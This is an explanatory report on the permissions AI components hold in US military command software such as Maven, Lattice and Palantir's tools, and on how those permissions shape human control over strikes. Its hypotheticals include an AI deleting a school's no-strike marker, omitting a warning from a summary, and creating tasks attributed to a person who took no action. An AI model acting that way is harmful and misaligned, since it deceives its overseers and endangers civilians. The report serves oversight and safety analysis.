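# Read, recommend and task permissions for AI in all-domain command software

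## What all-domain command software does and who commands forces

All-domain command software joins the sensors, units and weapons of a country's armed services in one network. The "domains" are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A commander can see on one screen what a satellite, a ship's radar and a drone have picked up, and can direct forces from any service in response. Artificial intelligence now runs inside such software, where it finds objects in video, ranks targets and drafts plans. An AI component is any model or AI agent that runs in the software and holds credentials there. The effects it can have depend heavily on whether its permissions allow it only to read the network's data, also to recommend actions to a person, or to send tasks to forces itself.

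### A capability made of many systems

The United States calls its version Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" refers to the services working together and "combined" to working with allies. The Pentagon added "combined" in 2023, four years after it set out the idea. CJADC2 is a concept rather than a single machine or programme. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 review from the US Congress's audit office, describes it as one that should guide what the services buy and upgrade.

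In a typical operations centre, data arrives from several systems on several displays, and analysts turn from one to the next, retyping what they find into yet another system. This is known as "swivel chair" analysis. CJADC2 is meant to address the problem by having the systems exchange the data themselves. The early slogan described a broader goal of connecting "every sensor to every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. A requirements document of October 2024 instead lists twelve functions that CJADC2 systems should be able to perform.

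It is hard to say how much of this exists. The Pentagon claimed in February 2024 to have a first working version (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). A year later GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework for measuring progress, and that its services and commands were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation. The Department of the Air Force's battle network alone involves more than 50 programmes, according to *Williams selected to lead DAF PAE C3BM*, a personnel notice from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. The Army is developing a separate command network called NGC2, which GAO has also reviewed.

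Because CJADC2 is a patchwork of systems, an AI component holds each permission in a particular system, not in CJADC2 as a whole. Its reach beyond that system depends on which other systems accept data or instructions from it.

### Maven Smart System

The main American platform is Maven Smart System, a map-based display with tools for acting on what the map shows. It grew out of Project Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) retells the project's history from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted AI to process and analyse drone video, and the deputy defence secretary approved the project in April 2017. Special operators in Somalia found the first models useless and disconnected them. Even after the models had started to help, more than half of their detections were wrong.

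Google, an early Maven partner, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-integration company, largely won the competition to build a display for Maven's detections, and its prototype became Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020. Two years later the corps was using it to pass "points of interest" to Ukraine, as many as 267 in one day, but Ukrainian forces did the firing.

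*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of the present system. The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The data include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models mark objects in the images. Analysts can question large language models in ordinary language, and these models also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action.

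According to CSIS, Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. The September figure came after a war with Iran in which US forces used the system to help strike thousands of targets. Palantir has claimed that the number of users doubles every six months. The figures fit that claim up to January 2026 and suggest slightly slower growth since.

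However, the number of users is a poor guide to how many people can order a strike. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), the Marine Corps files its routine situation reports through a Maven application, and since October 2026 its licence has covered every command in the service, including the reserves. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* describes how Maven has spread into logistics, supply chains and budgeting. All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, also use it.

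Maven's funding is clearer than its official status. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make it a "program of record" by the end of September. That status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Maven already had a contract, whose ceiling the Pentagon raised from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to widen access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). But in August 2026 a Pentagon official was still talking about evaluating "programmatic options".

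The deadline passed without a clear public answer. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) wrote in late November that the change had been ordered, but did not report that it had been completed. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to her who was directing the programme. By then the office in charge, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office, had become the Super Intelligence Office. The new name follows a presidential order on terminology and does not reflect a technical advance.

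### One target, from detection to assessment

Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher. US doctrine handles such a target in a six-phase cycle, which a student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes. The cycle starts with the commander's objectives, before anyone has seen the truck. The next five phases are target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. Splitting the middle phases into smaller steps makes it easier to see where AI can enter.

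The first step is detection. A computer-vision model picks the truck out of the video, and a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen. Identification means establishing whether the truck is a launcher or a crane, whether it is hostile or friendly, and whether it is alone on a road or parked beside a school. Maven lets a person confirm or reject the model's label at this point. Then someone has to nominate the truck as a target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the system in public in March 2026, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes his commentary. Three mouse clicks turned an object on the map into what he called a detection, which then moved into a workflow for action.

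The next step is weapon-target pairing, which means choosing which available weapon to use against which target. Starting from a ranking by Maven's recommender, the user compares the aircraft or batteries near the truck by time to strike, distance and fuel. A person must then approve the proposal before the software carries it out. In the tasking step, the software sends the instruction to a taskable asset, which is any machine, unit or person that can receive tasks through the software, and the asset makes the strike. For the assessment, sensors scan the same stretch of road again. If the launcher has survived, it may go back on the list.

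Stanley said that people had previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems to get this far, and now did it in one. A former senior defence official called the video an "extended Palantir commercial" and told DefenseScoop that viewers had wrongly concluded from it that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

### Read, recommend and task

In the workflow that Stanley showed, a person selects the target, chooses the weapon and orders the strike. Software could in principle hand much of that work to a model, and the permissions attached to the model's credentials determine how much it can do. Networks of this kind already restrict their human users in the same way. GAO describes a security strategy called zero trust, under which the network verifies everyone and everything that requests access, and users with different permissions see different data.

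The shared picture is the fused, live display of friendly, enemy and civilian objects that all users of the software see. Read permission is the right to query the shared picture and the data behind it without changing either. Recommend permission is the right to present ranked targets, weapon pairings or courses of action to a person who decides. Task permission is the right to send an instruction that a sensor, platform or weapon system receives and acts on.

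Publish permission, the right to add, label, change or delete objects in the shared picture, is often bundled with read permission and is easy to overlook. A model needs it to draw a box around a truck for other users, because the box changes what they see.

| Step | What an AI component could do there | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find the truck in the video and mark it on the map | Read and publish |
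| Identification | Check the truck against other intelligence and label it a launcher | Read and publish |
| Nomination | Place the launcher on a ranked list of proposed targets | Recommend |
| Pairing | Rank the weapons that could reach it in time | Recommend |
| Approval | Draft the case for the strike that the approving officer reads | Recommend |
| Tasking | Send the instruction to an aircraft or a battery | Task |
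| Strike | Redirect the aircraft on its way | Task |
| Assessment | Compare new images with old ones and mark the launcher destroyed | Read and publish |

Task permission can also apply much earlier than the table suggests. A component that is allowed to steer a drone's camera, but has no access to weapons, acts at the start of the chain because it affects which trucks anyone detects.

The former official quoted in DefenseScoop's account of the Feinberg memo drew a similar boundary between platforms for situational awareness and platforms for command and control, calling them "two fundamentally different things". The official said it would be "a big deal" if Maven stopped "just coming up with targets and then turning them over to humans for review". The boundary already seems less clear for human users, since CSIS describes them ordering strikes from the same interface they use to study the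 map. For an AI component, its permissions determine which side of the boundary it is on.

### Who commands forces

GAO defines command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by a commander over assigned forces. Under that definition, the authority belongs to a person, who uses the software as a tool.

Under American law, the chain of command for military operations runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and then to the commanders of the combatant commands. Seven of the eleven combatant commands cover regions of the world, and the other four do work that crosses regions, such as transport. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments prepare and provide the forces that the combatant commands use to conduct operations.

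A combatant commander holds combatant command over assigned forces. This is the broadest command relationship and includes organising and employing forces, assigning tasks, and directing training and logistics. The commander cannot delegate this authority but can delegate operational control, which is the authority to organise forces, give them missions and direct them in carrying those missions out. Tactical control is narrower still and covers only the detailed direction of movements and manoeuvres needed for a particular task.

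In the launcher example, the combatant commander might give operational control of a drone squadron to the officer who runs the air campaign, and that officer might give a ground commander tactical control of two drones for the afternoon. The ground commander can then send the two drones to look for the truck, but cannot reorganise the squadron or reassign it to another mission. Doctrine gives all of these authorities to commanders, and they cannot pass any of them to a program, whatever its credentials allow it to do.

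Orders come from people in the chain of command, and a task in the software only transmits them. The law gives the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, a similar role. The President may send orders to the combatant commanders through the Chairman, but the Chairman may not exercise command over any of the armed forces. Likewise, an aircrew that refuses a task sent through Maven disobeys the officer who ordered the strike. If no officer ordered it, the aircrew has not disobeyed an order.

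Unlike the aircrew, a drone whose software accepts any instruction with valid credentials will fly to the coordinates whether or not an officer authorised the message. A tired approving officer who sees one target on the screen, with one weapon already beside it, may not be so different in practice. Organisation theory distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. An AI component has no formal authority over forces under any of the three permissions, but it could acquire real authority without any change in the law. Which permission would give it real authority, the permission to read, to recommend or to task?

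## How command software grants permissions to an AI component

Permissions are easier to examine than authority because someone has to set them before a computer can enforce them. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) gave computer scientists a standard way to write them down, called the access matrix. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox, wanted a single model for the many mechanisms that stopped users and programs from harming one another's work.

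The matrix is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program that can act) and a column for each object (a thing that needs protection). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, and an empty cell means it has none. Lampson called subjects "domains" and rights "access attributes". In his example, one subject owns a file, can read and write it, and has given two other subjects the right to read it.

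A command post looking for the truck with the missile launcher might run three AI components. A detector finds objects in drone video, a targeting assistant ranks targets and pairs weapons with them, and a camera controller steers the drone's camera. A fires officer at the post decides on artillery and rocket strikes.

| Subject | Drone video | Shared picture | Strike proposals | Drone camera | Rocket battery |
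|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | read | read, publish | | | |
| Targeting assistant | | read | recommend | | |
| Camera controller | read | read | | task | |
| Fires officer | read | read, publish | approve | task | task |

Each row shows what one component can do, and each column shows everyone who can affect one asset. A safety reviewer would probably start with the rocket battery's column, where only the fires officer has an entry. The camera controller also has task permission, but only over a camera. Saying that a component "has task permission" therefore means little without naming the asset.

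People also have to change the matrix as they add drones and programs, and Lampson gave rules for this. The owner of an object can add any right over that object to any row. Other subjects can pass on a right only if their own copy of it is marked with a "copy flag". If every right could be passed on, a program that still had bugs could give its access to others. If the fires officer owns the battery in this sense, the officer can add "task" to the targeting assistant's row with one edit. A complete list of those who could cause the battery to fire must include everyone who can edit its column.

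The matrix also requires the system to know who sent each request. In Lampson's model, the system attaches the sender's identity to every message. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot change the first number. Without this protection, the targeting assistant could send requests under the fires officer's identity and get the permissions in the officer's row.

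Anduril and Palantir publish enough documentation to show how developers fill in such a matrix in real software. Both supply NGC2, the Army's new command network. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) names Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry as the products that will carry the network's data.

### Entities in Lattice

Lattice connects sensors, vehicles and command screens. Outside programs reach it mainly through three services, which Anduril's *Building with Lattice* lists as entities, tasks and objects. The objects service handles files and matters little here.

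An entity is a data record for something in the shared picture. Anduril's *Entities overview* calls friendly drones, radars and submarines "assets", and they may accept tasks. A "track" is something that sensors have detected but friendly forces do not control, such as an aircraft, a car or a person. "Geo-entities" are shapes on the map, such as an airfield or a zone for autonomous vehicles. The truck would be a track, with a position and a "disposition" that marks it as friendly, neutral or suspicious.

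To read the truck's record, a program requests it from the entities service by its identifier. Publishing uses a different call, which includes a field for whether the entity is live. Setting that field to "true" creates or updates the record, and setting it to "false" deletes it. Anduril's *Override entity components*, from an older edition of the documentation, describes another call that lets a user or service replace certain fields on a record that another program produced. An operator might use it to change the truck from unknown to suspect.

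Reading and publishing are separate calls, so Lattice could in principle let a component do one without the other. An AI component would usually be added to Lattice as what Anduril calls a data service, a module that enriches or modifies the data. Anduril gives "generative AI synthesis of track pictures" as one example. A model that summarises tracks for one analyst needs only read permission.

None of the three services corresponds specifically to recommend permission. A developer who wanted a model to propose targets could build a separate application or let the model mark tracks as high priority with an override, as Anduril suggests human operators do. With an override, Lattice would handle the recommendation as a change to the shared picture, and the model would need publish permission.

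### The life of a task

Anduril's *Tasks overview* uses the term "taskable agents" for taskable assets. The term has nothing to do with AI agents.

Suppose the fires officer wants a drone to take a closer look at the truck. Before anyone writes the task, the drone's software publishes the drone as an asset, along with a catalogue of the types of task it can perform. The sample drone's catalogue in Anduril's *Integrate an agent* lists two, visual identification and investigation. Lattice will not send an asset any task that is missing from its catalogue, according to *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, an older Anduril guide. The catalogue limits which tasks anyone can give the drone, but it does not list who may assign them.

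The officer selects the drone on the screen, fills in the details and presses a button labelled "Execute Task". Lattice then calls the tasks service to create the task. The main parts of that call are:

- a description in ordinary language, for people to read
- a specification, which gives the type of task and its details in a form that the drone's software can process
- an author, which is either a user or a system
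- an assignee, which is the asset that should carry out the task.

For an investigation, the specification contains the identifier of the truck's track or a set of coordinates. It can also set the drone's speed and the distance it should keep from the truck.

Lattice marks the new task as created, then as sent once it has passed the task to the drone. The drone's software then reports, in order, that it has received the message, acknowledges the task, intends to comply and is executing it. It can also reject the task, for instance because the details exceed what the drone can do. The last report is either "done" or "done, not OK", and after that nobody can update the task.

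The officer knows only what these reports contain. Lattice does not wait for the drone to confirm that it has received a task, so a drone whose connection drops silently may miss a task without anybody noticing. Anduril advises developers to have Lattice send regular "heartbeat" messages so that the drone's software can recognise a dead connection and reconnect.

If Lattice has not yet sent a task to an asset, a cancellation takes effect at once. After that, Lattice forwards the cancellation request to the asset, whose software accepts or rejects it. Anduril's sample code rejects the request if the task is active and returns the message "Task is already active, and cannot be cancelled." A manufacturer could instead write software that accepts every cancellation, but Lattice does not guarantee that an officer can cancel a task after it has been sent, whether the task came from an AI component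 or a colleague.

The task types in Anduril's older guide range from pointing a camera and circling a location to releasing a payload and carrying out a strike. They all use the same call to create a task, and only the specification and the assignee differ. A rule that let a program make this call without checking the specification would therefore allow it to request a strike as well as point a camera. The main remaining safeguard would be that an asset without "strike" in its catalogue would not receive a strike task.

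### One token for reading and tasking

Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* includes a complete Python program that creates a reconnaissance task. The program opens one connection to Lattice and identifies itself with one token, a string of characters sent with its requests. If the developer has filled in an entity's identifier, the program first reads that entity and attaches it to the task. It then creates the task. The identifier is blank in the published code, so running the code unchanged only creates a task, without reading an entity. In Anduril's test environment, the program sends a second token, which gives access to the environment itself.

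The program's row in an access matrix would have "read" under the shared picture and "task" under the drone, with one credential granting both. No one presses "Execute Task" either, because that button is on the operators' screen and code can create a task without it. A developer might copy this example for an AI component that was only meant to summarise tracks. The component would then hold a token that could also task drones, unless Lattice itself restricted the token.

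Lattice may well limit tokens in the field, but the example is developer documentation for a test environment with made-up data and does not show how fielded systems do this. Anduril's *Authenticate* describes a long-lived token that stays the same until someone replaces it and a short-lived token that the program renews automatically. The short-lived token is still in beta and not yet common in production. Anduril's instructions contain no step for limiting either token to a single service, although the company could do that when it issues credentials to a customer.

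Anduril does intend some separation. Its older guide tells developers that a robot "should only" use the calls for receiving tasks and reporting their status, and it reserves task creation for operators. But developers may not follow this instruction, and it is weak evidence that Lattice would block a robot that tried to create a task.

In one version of the sample code, the task's author is a system named "example-service". In another, it is a user, operator@example.com, although the comment beside it describes the author as the service creating the task. In both versions the calling program fills in the author field, whereas in Lampson's model the system supplies the sender's identity. Lattice may compare the author with the token before it accepts a task, but Anduril does not mention such a check. Without one, an AI component could create a task that the records attribute to a person who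 took no action.

### Palantir's tools and the confirmation setting

Recommend permission is much easier to find in Palantir's platform. Its tool for building assistants on large language models is *AIP Chatbot Studio*, formerly AIP Agent Studio. The assistants work with an "ontology", Palantir's term for an organisation's data arranged as types of object with links between them. In a command post, launchers, batteries and strike requests could each be an object type.

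The person who builds an assistant decides which tools the model can call. Palantir's *Tools* describes several, of which object queries, functions and actions matter most for permissions.

An object query is a fairly pure form of read permission. The builder chooses which object types, and optionally which of their properties, the model can access. The model can then filter and count those objects and follow the links between them. The command post could use this to let an assistant see the positions of friendly batteries but not the list of targets.

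Functions are harder to classify because they run code that the organisation's developers have written. A function might only calculate which batteries can reach the truck. But Palantir's *Agentic Workflows in Foundry*, a July 2026 set of answers to developers' questions, warns that a function can also start an agent that queries data, calls further tools and triggers actions. The function's return value may show none of this, so a reviewer has to check the code to know whether the function only reads data.

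The model makes changes through actions. An action can modify the ontology, according to a reply to AryanThadani02's question on Palantir's community forum, *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?* An action can also call a function or a webhook, which is a message to another system. The builder chooses whether the action runs in manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, the model fills in the values that the action needs, and the user can correct them before confirming. In automatic mode, the software runs the action without asking for confirmation. The model asks the user for missing information in either mode.

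Suppose developers at the command post write an action called "send fire mission". It has blanks for a target, a weapon and a time, and its webhook sends the completed mission to the rocket battery. In manual mode, the targeting assistant has recommend permission. It fills in the launcher as the target, the battery as the weapon and 14:20 as the time, and a form with these values appears on the fires officer's screen. The officer can change the time before confirming, and the battery receives the mission only if the officer confirms it.

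In automatic mode the assistant fills in the same launcher, battery and time, and the battery receives the mission, so the assistant has task permission. The model, its instructions, its data and the action are the same in both cases. The only differences are the setting and, as a result, the assistant's cell in the battery's column, which changes from empty to "task".

Nobody can tell from a description of the model whether it recommends or tasks. A statement that a command "uses a language model for targeting" fits both settings. Anyone with the right to edit the assistant can switch between them without a new model or a new connection to the weapon. For anyone overseeing such a system, knowing who holds that right is at least as important as knowing the current setting.

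The setting does this only for actions that send tasks. If an action only changes the label on a truck, confirmation separates suggesting an edit from publishing it, though even an edit can have larger effects if another program acts on the label. Manual mode also guarantees only that someone clicked, not that they looked carefully.

For agents that write a lot of data, Palantir recommends a stricter arrangement. The agent only proposes a change, ordinary code applies it, and a "human, validator, or eval" checks the outcome. The model would then not make the call that sends the task. But a validator is a program and an "eval" is an automated test, so a developer could follow the advice in full without including any person. The command post would have to add a human approval step itself.

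### Whose permissions an agent uses

A list of tools does not fully determine what an agent can do, because the agent also acts under an identity that has its own permissions. Palantir distinguishes several arrangements of identity and permissions.

A developer who runs an agent on a local machine can let it use the developer's own login. The agent then has all the developer's access, and the organisation must also secure the software on that machine. This is convenient for testing, but it would be a poor choice for an agent in a live command post if its developer had wide access.

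Palantir recommends a narrow service identity for an agent that many people share or that runs with no user present. The agent gets its own row in the matrix, with access to only the object types, functions and actions it needs. Palantir's *Scoped permissions* describes a beta feature that sets this up automatically. The platform creates the agent's credentials and limits them to a scope that depends partly on the ontology the developer selects when publishing the agent. The developer does not have to put a token or password in the agent's code.

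An agent can also act on behalf of its user, with that user's permissions. Palantir recommends this where each user should see only certain records, or where the organisation needs to trace each request to a user. A targeting assistant would work within a supply clerk's permissions when the clerk asks it a question, and within the fires officer's, which include tasking the battery, when the officer does. If the assistant also has the "send fire mission" action in automatic mode, it can send a mission during the officer's session but not during the clerk's.

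The same assistant, with the same tools, could therefore have three different rows in the matrix, depending on the identity it runs under. With a narrow service identity, it might have no access to the battery. Under the officer's identity it would have the officer's access, and under its developer's login it would have whatever access the developer had accumulated. An inspector would need to see both the tool list and the identity, because neither alone shows which tasks the assistant can send.

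Maven Smart System runs on Palantir's platform, so the people who configure it presumably face the same choices, but their settings are not public. The approval step in the Pentagon's March 2026 demonstration is consistent with an action in manual mode, but it does not show how Maven's other workflows are configured or whose permissions its language models use.

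## Reading and changing the shared picture

The detector and the targeting assistant in the command post look at the same map, but only the detector can change what everyone else sees on it. Publish permission can therefore cause aircraft to move, while read permission is more or less harmless compared with any permission that involves weapons.

### What a component learns by reading

A component with strict read permission cannot change the shared picture or its data, or send anything to other programs or machines. It can affect others only by answering the person who asked.

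It can still access a great deal of information. CSIS describes Maven's interface as combining the locations, capabilities and constraints of friendly forces with information about civilians in the area. A component that could query all of this might find where each rocket battery is, and that one has two rockets left and no resupply until morning. If the plans are in the same system, it could read those too.

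Joining data can also reveal things that no single source contains. Suppose a component has no access to the order for a river crossing, but it can see that a bridging company has drawn twice its usual fuel, that nobody in the company has leave after Thursday, and that drones have photographed the same stretch of riverbank four nights running. None of these facts is very secret, but together they reveal most of the order, so withholding it protects less than its owners might expect. The 179 data sources in Central Command's version of Maven make nearly 16,000 possible pairs, far more than analysts could compare by hand.

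The military can apply the same method to people. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes how AI can combine location records, social media posts and other data to reconstruct people's movements, associations and habits. These inferences can be wrong, for example when software flags a joke as a security threat.

But this knowledge has an effect only when an output reaches someone, such as an analyst who reads an answer or an enemy who obtains a copy. Working out the date of the crossing doesn't move the bridging company out of its depot. A misaligned AI with strict read permission could know exactly which air-defence battery had run out of missiles and still have no way to use that fact if nobody asked it questions.

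A reviewer of such a component should therefore look mainly at where its outputs go. The reviewer should also check query logs, because reading leaves no trace in the picture. According to the Brennan Center, the Army warned in 2025 that nobody could tell whether unauthorised users could access the applications and data in a battlefield communications system designed by Palantir and Anduril. The Army has apparently mitigated the problem since.

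### Publishing to everyone at once

All Maven users share one live view, so when a detection model publishes a box around a truck, they all see the box.

Other programs can also use an AI system's detections. CSIS describes an example from Palantir in which Maven took in detections from an outside AI system and made them available to its AI assistants. If the outside system had mislabelled a crane as a launcher, an assistant with only read permission could tell an officer that there was a launcher on the road, and the officer might never see the image.

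Publish permission is also broader than a detector needs. A detector only has to add and label objects, such as a box marked "unconfirmed", but the same permission lets it delete a marker that a person has placed. Lattice uses one call for both, so a rule that allowed adding and blocked deleting would have to check the contents of the call.

### Secrecy rules and integrity rules

Early work on military computer security mostly concerned who could read what. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government, published a formal model of secrecy. In their model, every program and file has a level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret. A program may read only files at or below its own level, so one cleared for secret data cannot open a top-secret file. It may write only to files at or above its own level, so it cannot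 copy secret data into an unclassified file.

The rule on writing lets an unclassified program add data to a top-secret file that it is not allowed to read, because this reveals no secrets. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed this problem later in the 1970s. He gave programs and files levels of integrity, meaning roughly how far people can trust them, and reversed both rules. In the table, C stands for the secrecy level and I for the integrity level.

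| Model | A program may read an object if | A program may write to an object if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and LaPadula (secrecy) | C(program) ≥ C(object) | C(program) ≤ C(object) |
| Biba (integrity) | I(program) ≤ I(object) | I(program) ≥ I(object) |

Suppose the detector works on commercial satellite images. It is unclassified, and nobody has tested it on images taken in snow. The shared picture is secret, and officers rely on it when they order strikes. Bell and LaPadula's rules would let the detector add objects to the picture but not read it. Biba's rules would stop it from adding them, because its integrity level is lower than the picture's. It would have to put the objects in a separate, less trusted layer until a person confirmed them. Strictly applied, Biba's rule on reading would also keep trusted programs from using that layer, so a working system needs an exception for whoever confirms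 the objects.

A command could therefore enforce all its secrecy rules and still let an untested model shape what its commanders see. Zero trust does not solve this, because verifying that a label came from the detector does not establish that the label is right. People can confirm or reject labels in Maven, but CSIS does not describe what other users and programs can do with a label before someone reviews it. Biba's rules would govern those uses.

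### How often the labels are right

The public figures on accuracy are few and old. According to the Brennan Center, Maven's algorithms in 2024 could reportedly identify a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. The Brennan Center did not produce these figures itself and gives no details of the test.

If those figures are right, the models would have correctly labeled about three in ten tanks in snow. The figures don't show how often the models labeled something else a tank, which can matter more. If a drone filmed 1,000 vehicles in good weather, ten of them tanks, and a model mislabeled 5 percent of the others as tanks (an invented rate), the map would show six real tanks and about 50 false ones.

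The models may well have improved since 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, has run the computer-vision side of Maven. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims progress on making the agency's models "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but gives no numbers or conditions. Better evidence may exist in the Pentagon inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*. That report is classified, and so is its one recommendation, which remains open.

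### Reports without an analyst

NGA also lets machines produce whole intelligence reports. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in June 2025 that some of its products were "100 percent machine-generated", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. NGA had designed a label for these products because he wanted combatant commanders, the defence secretary and the President to know when they were reading one. The label distinguishes between a machine analysing the image and a machine distributing the result, and software fills it in automatically.

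In Biba's terms, the label gives a reader some information about a report's integrity level, but it does not stop anyone from acting on the report. Whitworth said that a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, from March 2026, reports Whitworth as saying that Maven would begin sending wholly machine-generated intelligence to commanders by June 2026, which would put the start of these reports a year later. The 2026 date is probably a mistake, because Breaking Defense had already published the same quotation in June 2025, about products that NGA was then circulating.

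There is little sign of a new launch in June 2026 either. On 16 June Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described a process in which computer vision goes through an image first and an analyst then interprets it. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, which covers his talk, mentions no new reports made without analysts. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (Bredenkamp, 2026), NGA's current director similarly told Congress that analysts use Maven's detections to sort images quickly. Wholly machine-made reports have most likely existed since at least mid-2025 alongside a larger body of work involving analysts, but their share is unclear.

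### A missing no-strike marker

Maven marks no-strike zones and friendly forces with blue outlines, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppose the truck with the missile launcher has parked beside a school, and an AI component deletes the school's outline. Strict read permission would not allow this, but publish permission might. A detector could produce the same map without deleting anything, if people relied on it to find schools and it missed one. In either case, the officer sees an ordinary building and nothing on the screen suggests checking it again.

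The closest real case is the American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most public information about the strike comes from unnamed officials.

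The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating the two by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. The note went into a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. People reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database.

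No AI component is known to have removed a marker at Minab, and there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Klare (2026) notes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. According to later accounts, which are compatible with this, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence, but it did not. If they took the absence of a warning to mean that Maven had checked the site, the empty space on the map misled them as much as a false label would have. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it.

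### A false track

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on live warning screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), this was a distortion. NORAD was testing software on its computers, and the simulated attack passed into the regular warning display for reasons nobody fully explained. Months later NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

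The false attack appeared at the same time at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, and at the Pentagon's command centre. NORAD alerted its interceptor forces, and ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the President was supposed to command a nuclear war also took off, without the President on board.

The test software had no permission to launch aircraft. It only changed what officers saw, but that was enough to put aircraft in the air because the officers followed their procedures. In the terms used for AI components, the software had publish permission but not recommend or task permission.

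Sources disagree on how far the alert went. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. The memo is in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a set of White House papers from less than two weeks after the event. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but his memo was secret, and it is better evidence than Kimball's account.

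A smaller fault caused a similar alarm on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. While that instruction stood, anything that could change a digit on the screen could trigger the same response, so publishing a number was almost the same as sending a task. However, the instruction covered only precautions, and nothing on the display could have launched a nuclear weapon.

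### A summary that leaves out one report

Suppose the fires officer asks an assistant with strict read permission to summarise everything known about the building next to the launcher. The assistant finds 40 reports, including an analyst's note that the building is now a school. Its summary leaves out that note, and the officer orders the strike.

The assistant has not changed the shared picture, and the note is still in the database. An access log would contain only ordinary queries. But the officer now has a false belief about the building, much as if someone had deleted the marker. Strict read permission limits what the assistant can change in the software, but not what the officer does after reading its answer.

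Summarizing differs from publishing mainly in how many people an error affects. A deleted marker disappears for everyone, while a bad summary misleads the officer who asked for it, and a colleague who opens the original reports could still find the note. This protection weakens as more people use the same assistant. If every officer in a command asks the same model about the building and it leaves out the note each time, the effect is close to deleting the note for all of them. It is unclear how many of Maven's users rely on its language models for summaries.

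The summary also shows that reading is close to recommending. By choosing which reports to mention, the assistant has influenced whether the officer thinks there is a target at all, even though it has not ranked a target or proposed a weapon.

### Would other sensors and analysts catch the error?

One could object that none of these errors would last long, because a command has many sensors and many people looking at them. The 1979 alarm is good evidence for this. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that the attack on their screens did not match data direct from the sensors. The warning satellites showed no launches, and radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Brown wrote that officials had judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*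 puts it at eight.

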